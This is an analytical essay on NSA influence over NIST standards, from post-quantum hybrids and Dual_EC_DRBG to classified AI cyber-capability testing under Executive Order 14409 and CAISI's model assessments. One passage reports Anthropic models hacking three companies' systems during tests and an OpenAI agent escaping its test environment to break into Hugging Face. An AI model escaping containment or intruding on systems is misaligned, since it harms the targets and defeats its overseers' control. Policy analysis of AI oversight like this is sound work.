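The NSA told operators of its systems that it had confidence in ML-KEM and did not require a hybrid for security. It argued that hybrids mean more code, more combinations to test and more ways for two products to fail to connect. Operators would also have to change their systems a second time, to remove the elliptic curve once quantum computers had made it useless. These drawbacks are real, particularly for military equipment that stays in service for decades, but they are a matter of inconvenience.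 A user who relies on ML-KEM alone loses all protection if it turns out to be insecure.

In spring 2025 the IETF's TLS group adopted a draft specification for ML-KEM alone. The IETF decides by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. By Bernstein's count, 22 people supported adoption, two of them with conditions, and seven opposed it. He appealed, arguing that this was not consensus and that the IETF was helping the NSA weaken everyone's security. Supporters replied that nobody would have to use the specification and that some customers needed one. Both points are true, but Dual_EC_DRBG was also optional, and government purchasing helped spread it.

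NIST has allowed hybrids throughout. When it proposed a timetable for retiring elliptic curves, Bernstein asked on its mailing list whether the ban would also cover hybrids. Another participant in the thread, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, read the rules as permitting hybrids but giving no credit for the elliptic curve after 2035. NIST later included advice on building hybrids in its key-exchange guidelines.

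Hybrids have so far prevailed in practice. Red Sift's *post quantum key establishment ten years later* reports that all modern browsers support one, and the IETF has published a standard for three combinations, RFC 10024. In an advisory on 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators who need a hybrid to follow that standard. Valsorda reads this as a hurried reversal, because the most widely available combination uses Curve25519, which the NSA treats as suspect in the same advisory. He also thinks the reversal makes it more believable that the NSA only wanted fewer components, as it had earlier explained.

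### HAWK

NIST had meanwhile asked for more signature schemes, to avoid depending so heavily on one kind of mathematics. One candidate was HAWK, which uses a different lattice problem from ML-KEM. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found its attack on a shortened AES, had also found an attack on HAWK while working with one researcher. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model worked for about 60 hours.

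The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits, so a scheme that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

Outsiders could check Anthropic's results without having to trust the company. Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and check that it recovers keys and forges signatures. Checking the company's less dramatic result on AES takes much more expert effort.

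HAWK is good evidence for open review because it failed before NIST could standardise it or anyone relied on it. It gives less reason for confidence in human reviewers, who had studied the scheme for two years without finding the attack.

On 16 November Anthropic showed several cryptographers a new quantum algorithm for attacking some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and published the work two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the attack poses no practical threat. The attack's advantage appears as each structured block of the lattice grows, but NIST's standards fix each block at 256 numbers and gain strength by using more blocks. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, the new attack would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions, and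 older attacks need less computation.

The group expects the method to improve. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using hybrids, and standardising schemes based on other mathematics. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Readers who disagree can check the published papers.

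### The undisclosed weaknesses

The NSA's December advisory was prompted by weaknesses that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found in cryptography now in use. The companies revealed the discoveries on 5 December, after telling the US government and consulting it closely about what to disclose and when. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

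Three days earlier, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) had said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In a press release the same day, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their transition. The two messages are compatible if an attack exists but requires very large resources. Without the details, outsiders could not tell how large.

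Without full details, people relied on guesses and partial leaks. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But the NSA's advisory still accepts RSA as a stopgap, and *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) says, citing the *Financial Times*, that RSA is safe from this discovery. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) reports an unnamed source's claim that P-256 was "broken", but warns that cryptographers use the word for any attack that beats expectations.

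Valsorda infers from the algorithms the advisory leaves out that 256-bit curves are in trouble. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. He points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the same list would have appeared with or without a new attack. The companies' later statement does not settle the question.

NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, was slower and vaguer than the NSA. It posted its statement on the evening of 3 December (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithm and seemed to address only Anthropic's published lattice work. His understanding is that the outside experts who know more have had to promise secrecy.

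Some confirmation comes from outside the US government. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid". His agency has the expertise to judge, but it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels and referred questions about its origin to the NSA. The companies provide stronger evidence, because the two competitors made their findings separately and both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) reports that Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, in March 2027.

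All this makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real, but it doesn't let an outsider measure them. If they affect elliptic curves, the companies could in principle prove it without revealing the method. Someone could hash a public phrase to produce a point whose multiplier nobody knows, and the companies could publish the multiplier. Anyone could check the answer instantly, much as EFF proved in 1998 that it could break DES. But if the attack still takes too much computation to run in full, the companies could only demonstrate it on smaller curves, and hostile governments would also learn from a convincing demonstration that the search is worth funding.

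Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing the attack could expose traffic before people can replace the vulnerable methods, whereas publishing the origin of Q would have harmed nobody with honest intentions. The NSA is also recommending algorithms that other people designed in public. A user who still suspects a trap can adopt a hybrid, which is at least as hard to break as the stronger of its two parts. A hybrid protects against a bad recommendation, but not against the expense and outages of a rushed change.

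As Soghoian points out, only people with access to classified records can say whether the NSA already knew of the problem. Wang suspects that it had known since 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its list of algorithms for classified information, and that it kept quiet to read other people's traffic. But the agency had an innocent reason to prefer larger curves, because it was asking for higher security throughout. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is also weak evidence against Wang's theory.

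During the AES competition, NIST worried that it might receive a warning it could not explain to the public. It received none then, but it has received one now. Soghoian reports that NIST is reassessing the older standards and will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring them. Unless someone releases the research first, the public will be able to comment on NIST's dates but not on the main evidence for them.

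## The AI institute and the NSA's classified testing, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI found the new cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and they told the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports for the news site Axios that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google also told NIST's AI institute about their progress, in private talks that went back to the summer. In 2024, President Biden's administration had divided the testing of AI models between the two agencies, putting the institute in charge of dealing with the companies and giving the NSA a narrower, classified task. By the end of 2026, the NSA had much more authority over testing than the institute.

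### Unclassified tests at NIST, classified tests at the NSA

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the President signed an executive order on AI safety. The institute could not compel companies to hand over their models, so it negotiated with them, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting and did not cover every leading developer. The institute still published some results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on one new model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

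In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing by classification. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum also made the institute the companies' main point of contact for testing, so a developer would normally deal with a civilian agency first.

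The following month the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chaired. The members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and the Defense Department's members included the NSA. The institute therefore had regular technical ties with the NSA about a year after its founding. It had good reason to include these agencies, because it takes a specialist to judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is actually dangerous. Many of those specialists work in defence and the national laboratories, often with information they can't publish.

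President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new charter. The charter, which appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, limits the institute to leading unclassified evaluations. It requires the institute to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but sets out no procedure for disagreements.

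Some of the institute's other duties are harder to reconcile with neutrality. It looks for back doors in adversaries' AI systems but has no matching instruction for American ones. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Slides from March 2026 list encouraging the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China among its focus areas (NIST, 2026). A foreign government could reasonably be cautious about comparisons of American and Chinese models from an agency with these duties, even if the measurements are accurate.

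The institute has also worked with other governments on testing methods. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the institute founded an international network in November 2024 that now has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network has published a list of agreed practices for measuring what AI models can do.

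### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model whose abilities pass a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the agencies to define that threshold within 60 days, by 1 August.

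Commerce and NIST have a small part in this:

| Task | Who does it | Part for Commerce and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) | The three must consult them |
| Decide that a model is a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | Not among the officials the director must consult |
| Design a voluntary framework with AI developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The three must consult them |
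| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | None |

The order has a separate list of people for the director to consult on this decision: the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA, and others from the Defense Department. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models pass it, or does both, though both is the most natural reading. The order doesn't mention the AI institute.

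Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies. Developers and the government choose these partners together. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, although some news reports counted them back from public release. A company that planned to give its partners a model on 1 March could give the government access from 30 January, and the public might not get the model until much later. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

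The order says that none of this may be read as a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also says that the government's access should be subject to confidentiality, security and "use" requirements, but leaves their content to the framework. The order therefore does not settle whether the NSA may use what it learns from a company's unreleased model in its own intelligence work.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could help somebody make a pathogen. The institute's charter includes biological and chemical risks, so the order did not replace all of its work.

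The Congressional Research Service saw other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order gives the agencies no new money. If the government collects sensitive details of every leading model, its systems become a target for spies.

### The NSA as a customer

Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI. It directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff and to make sure these systems are reliable and controllable. The NSA's AI Security Center, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence are to help companies protect their data centres and models, which could include joint testing. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the agencies had until October to start a programme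 with the AI companies for sharing intelligence about threats and attacking models together to find their flaws. They had the same deadline to agree on standard methods for testing national security systems.

The NSA was already using such models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some of the agency's staff could no longer use one of Anthropic's most capable models. The NSA tests models for their ability to help attackers, advises companies on protecting them, and has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. These roles give it plenty of relevant experience, but also a reason to prefer that its own staff get some capabilities early and that people outside the agency learn about them late.

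### The order to stop publishing

The institute was in trouble before the executive order. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about new agreements under which the institute would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the institute had been instructed to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its AI order.

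On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had directed the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the article, describes a pause while the government implemented the executive order. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The institute could still test models internally and work with other agencies.

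The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said more vaguely in public that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success." The Commerce Department declined to tell Axios why the order gave the institute no role. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work the institute was already doing.

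Neither Gizmodo's summary nor the later complaints from Congress attribute the halt to the NSA. The NSA gained from the new arrangement, but the known instruction to stop publishing came from the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a report by the news site The Information that, six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage the institute jointly. If Cairncross accepted promptly, he was already helping to run the institute when he told it to stop publishing.

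The institute's test results also seem to have had little effect on June's biggest decision, the Commerce Department's use of export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the institute appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Officials briefed Fall on the model's capabilities and later had him hold technical meetings with Anthropic. He resigned in July, about three months after taking the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

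### A framework the public has not seen

The administration met its August deadline. Citing a White House official, Rozen (2026) reported on 3 August in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the details of the tests were settled and that officials were about to discuss them with developers. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents strengthened the case for government testing. The official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

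The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The executive order provides for access only to covered frontier models, so the NSA wants more than the order provides. A practical argument for this is that the agency can't tell whether a model passes the threshold without testing it.

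By early September the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports criticism from Protect Democracy, which campaigns against abuses of executive power, and allegations that the framework could hide corruption. Whether or not the allegations are true, outsiders can't check that officials treat competing companies alike without seeing the text. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

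Control of AI policy meanwhile moved closer to the White House and the intelligence agencies. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump chose Clayton in early October to head a new task force on AI. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. News followed a week later that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official explained to The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions about AI.

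The institute became CAISSI at about the same time, but only because Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" applied across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to change its communications and digital systems. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

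In his article of 6 December, VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He names the companies involved in the cryptographic work but not his sources or the models, and he approves of what the government is doing. If he is right, the ban on mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 describes only the formal position. A company that has watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's models offline may not feel free to ignore a request from the NSA.

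### What the institute has published since June

The halt ended for at least one kind of report. On 17 July, less than six weeks after news of the halt, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long and explains the tests in some detail. The institute's staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. To check their setup, they reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks. They then compared GLM-5.2 with other models on tests of software engineering, hacking, science and mathematics, and combined the results into a single scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance on some task would, with 400 more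 points, have odds of 10 to 1, or

10 ÷ 11 ≈ 91 per cent.

They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Some of the tests were public and some were not. These are the scores, in per cent, on two tests of software engineering and two of hacking:

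| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

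GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test of software engineering and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the institute found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. One likely reason for the difference is that models can learn public questions and their answers during training, which raises their scores without making them more capable. PortBench may also be a harder test of different skills. Either way, the result shows why a tester might keep questions private for reasons unrelated to national security.

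The institute described PortBench and published the scores with error margins, so readers can see what it claims to have measured, though they have to trust the institute about the questions. With a public test such as ExploitBench, they can also repeat the work. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control through each one.

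The institute's next report, released with its British counterpart on 23 July, also used ExploitBench. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a score of 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2. The earlier report had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4. Changed settings could explain the difference, which readers can see only because both results are public.

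The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no defenders, so the single success shows that the model can attack small, badly protected systems on its own, but does not show that it could defeat a well-run security team.

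These reports are difficult to reconcile with a simple security argument for the halt. The institute publicly reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build attacks on software in ten tests, and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 in the same way, so a criminal could act on this information more easily than on a report about a closed American model, whose developer can block users. The warning is also useful to companies considering the Chinese models.

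The GLM-5.2 report also gives results for American models. The institute tested non-public versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some protections switched off, so the developers must still have been cooperating. But it published the scores for comparison with a Chinese model's. The report shows how well the American models can hack, but almost nothing about other dangers, such as how useful they would be to someone making a weapon.

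On 28 October the company Scale AI introduced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the institute, and published its results for about 30 models. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject. The questions concern procedures with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised the danger. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

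On 24 November the institute released a draft guideline, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The draft is a Special Publication, the same type of document as the one that recommended Dual_EC_DRBG. The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February, which is about twice as long as NIST allowed for the draft containing Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005.

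The institute can still publish methods, as well as assessments of Chinese models. The administration does not seem to have announced an end to the pause, and the institute's two known assessments since June are of Chinese models. Officials may have lifted the pause quietly or limited it to American models. If they limited it, accurate reports about weak safeguards in Chinese models would still mislead readers, who could not tell how often the institute found similar problems in American ones.

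### Objections from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, before the GLM-5.2 report came out. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported the government's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, but he complained about the lost publications. He argued that public findings help other researchers and that the institute's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let the institute keep working alongside other agencies and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

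The order tells the agencies building the benchmark to share assessments "as appropriate", and its next sentence has the NSA's director decide which models are covered. Budd also wrote that the order lets the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text is less definite about that. A director who controls the classified threshold would still have considerable influence over what others learn about it.

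Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Lutnick a more hostile letter on 13 August. He asked why Burns and Fall had left, why the testing agreements had been deleted and why reports were blocked. The letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one passage and as a removal by the White House in another (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna's main worry was that the institute had no permanent head while Chinese models were improving quickly.

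Khanna pointed to a second gap in the institute's publications. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The institute had reported on this for DeepSeek in September 2025. Khanna cited press reports that it had since stopped publishing such results, and the GLM-5.2 assessment supports his claim, because it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship. Neither the NSA's influence nor the danger of cyberattacks easily explains this omission, which suggests that the administration's wishes about China, or a lack of staff, also affect what the institute publishes.

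### Liu's proposal for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no one outside to catch mistakes. This would be a weakness even if the NSA were entirely honest, because a benchmark can have faulty questions or a badly chosen threshold that the people who built it are poorly placed to notice.

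Liu accepts that the benchmark should stay classified. She first proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, which are private non-profit or university organisations that work mainly for the government. She names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do after outside assessors check a product in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. She concedes that this would take more time and money, but thinks it manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

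Liu's second remedy concerns the trusted partners that get early access to covered models. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. She wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. That would be a modest but real job for NIST, and the published criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark. A bank that failed to get access could at least see which condition it had not met.

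The assessors are the weaker part of the plan. They would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The department would appoint the assessors and already pays them, and the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses has long done mathematical research for the NSA. Such assessors could catch technical errors, which is most of what Liu asks of them. They would be less likely to contradict the NSA on a question in which it had a strong interest, and the public would not see their findings.

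Neither remedy would make the institute's position secure. Congress has written NIST's cryptographic duties into law, but not the institute's AI testing. The institute is also small. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million and reports that its British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. VandeHei claims that only the NSA has the skill and people to test the top models. Transformer says the institute has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to it. The two claims are partly compatible, because a few excellent researchers can evaluate a model but can't match the size of the NSA's staff or its access to secrets.

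A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the institute's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Some members of Congress have instead discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

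## Where the comparison with AI evaluation holds and where it fails

In each of the main cryptographic cases, the NSA knew something that the users of a NIST standard did not. The table compares these cases with the classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities, which Executive Order 14409 assigned largely to the NSA. The times run from the year NIST issued each standard.

| Case | What was secret | Could outsiders check it? | How the truth came out | After how long |
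|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES key (1977) | The NSA's request for 48 bits | They could see that 56 bits was short, but not that the NSA had wanted fewer | EFF built a search machine; the NSA released its own history | 21 years; 30 years |
| DES S-boxes (1977) | The design rules and the attack they resisted | Not until they rediscovered the attack | Biham and Shamir published the attack; Coppersmith published the rules | About 13 years; 17 years |
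| Clipper (1994) | The cipher and the format of the access field | Only by experimenting with a finished device | Blaze tested a card; the government declassified the cipher | Months; 4 years |
| Curve seeds (2000) | How the NSA made them | They could test the curves for known weaknesses, but not trace the seeds | An Anthropic model worked out the generator | 26 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2006) | Whether the NSA kept the number d | They could prove that a back door was possible, but not that anyone had the key | Snowden's leaks, then NIST's emails | 7 years, and still no direct proof |
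| AI benchmark (2026) | Questions, scoring and threshold | No | It has not | Not yet |

Outsiders could study or test some part of the system in all five cryptographic cases, but the public can't study any part of the AI benchmark. Biham and Shamir could analyze the DES tables, and Blaze could feed false data to a Clipper card until the card accepted some of it.

Few people have compared the two histories explicitly. One suggestion in online discussions of AI safety is that NIST could write AI criteria that overlook something dangerous the NSA is doing, and that international groups should write the criteria instead. However, ISO, an international body, adopted Dual_EC_DRBG a year before NIST did. Kostyuk and Landau published their study of the generator in 2022, before the AI institute existed. Liu's objection to the NSA both setting and applying the threshold, which the Federation of American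 Scientists published, is general. Most of the comparison below is therefore inference from the two histories.

### What the institute needs from the NSA

The Bureau had no cryptographers when it asked for ciphers in 1973, and three decades later NIST still relied on the NSA to understand elliptic curves. The AI institute starts from a stronger position because thousands of people outside government study AI models, and it employs a few of the best. The NSA's advantage is its knowledge of real cyber operations, such as which steps of an attack on a defended network are difficult. The institute also has other advisers, as its TRAINS taskforce included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

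Classification creates another kind of dependence. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the institute's agreements with the three companies provide for testing in classified environments. Classified testing lets the institute use sensitive questions but may prevent it from publishing what it learns. The institute also needs the companies' cooperation, because a developer can stop sending models, whereas IBM could not take DES back once the Bureau had published it.

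The two cases also differ in whose reputation is at stake. A foreign bank might have hesitated to use a random-number generator recommended by a spy agency, so NIST's approval was valuable to the NSA. With the AI benchmark, the NSA's director openly decides which models are covered and NIST only advises, so a bad decision would hurt the NSA's reputation first.

NIST risks its reputation more in its unclassified work, such as the November draft guideline on measuring uplift. If testers elsewhere adopt the guideline, they will also miss anything it overlooks, much as foreign users of DES inherited its short key. Critics can object to the draft before NIST finishes it, but NIST ignored the critics of Dual_EC_DRBG who had the same chance, so publication helps only if NIST is willing to act on the criticism.

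### How secret questions could tilt a score

The NSA told the banking committee that it had generated P and Q in a secure, classified way. AI developers now have to take the benchmark's questions similarly on trust.

Suppose a tester has 100 hacking tasks and a model can solve 50 of them. If the tester picked 40 tasks at random, the model would solve about 20. A tester who already knows the model's results could choose 40 tasks that it solves, 40 that it fails, or any mix, and so produce any score from 0 to 100 per cent. Each task might look reasonable on its own. A designer who tries one seed after another until one produces a weak curve has the same sort of freedom.

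Even an honest tester can bias the results. Test questions often turn out to be faulty, and staff who look harder for faults when a score surprises them will push the results towards what they expected. Outsiders can notice if the questions deleted from a public benchmark all favoured one company, but only cleared colleagues can notice this in a classified one.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted an AI evaluation. The known interference, the order to stop publishing reports in June 2026, came from the White House. There was no public proof of a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 either, but Shumow and Ferguson had shown exactly how one would work. Suspicion of the AI benchmark has much less support. However, outsiders have had no opportunity to look for evidence, so its absence is not very reassuring.

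### The vulnerabilities equities process

The NSA's interest in hacking gives it a specific reason to keep some software flaws secret. If it knows of a flaw in widely used software and the maker does not, it can use the flaw to break into foreign systems. Telling the maker would protect everyone who uses the software, but the flaw would stop being useful to the NSA as customers installed the fix. The government decides whether to tell the maker through the vulnerabilities equities process, where "equities" means the competing interests of its agencies.

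The first Trump administration published the charter for this process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes it as a response to demands for openness, which had grown after the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA attack tools. The leak ended the secrecy that made the tools valuable to the NSA, and in May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used one of them and disrupted British hospitals.

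The charter favours disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. An agency that discovers a new flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies on a review board, including the CIA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce, and they have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the decision. The agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If they cannot agree, the board votes. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the product's maker is normally told within seven business days. The board reviews withheld flaws every year.

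The charter lets agreements with companies or foreign governments limit what US officials do with information about a flaw, and this exception could matter for AI testing. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access to unreleased models subject to confidentiality terms, which the administration has not published. If those terms cover flaws that a model finds during a test, the board might never decide on some of them, although the model's developer could still report them to the software's maker.

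AI models also find flaws faster than officials can discuss them. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), co-written by President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel, argues that the large number of flaws AI will discover requires changes to the process. The paper also notes that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous, so the agency does not always argue for keeping them secret.

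The charter covers flaws but has no procedure for deciding who should get a model that can find them. Anthropic had to decide that for Mythos Preview in 2026, and gave about 40 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* calls the programme an attempt to build a private-sector equities process. Ben Buchanan, one of the two former officials interviewed there, advises Anthropic. The CyberWire, citing Axios, reports that the NSA was also using the model, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

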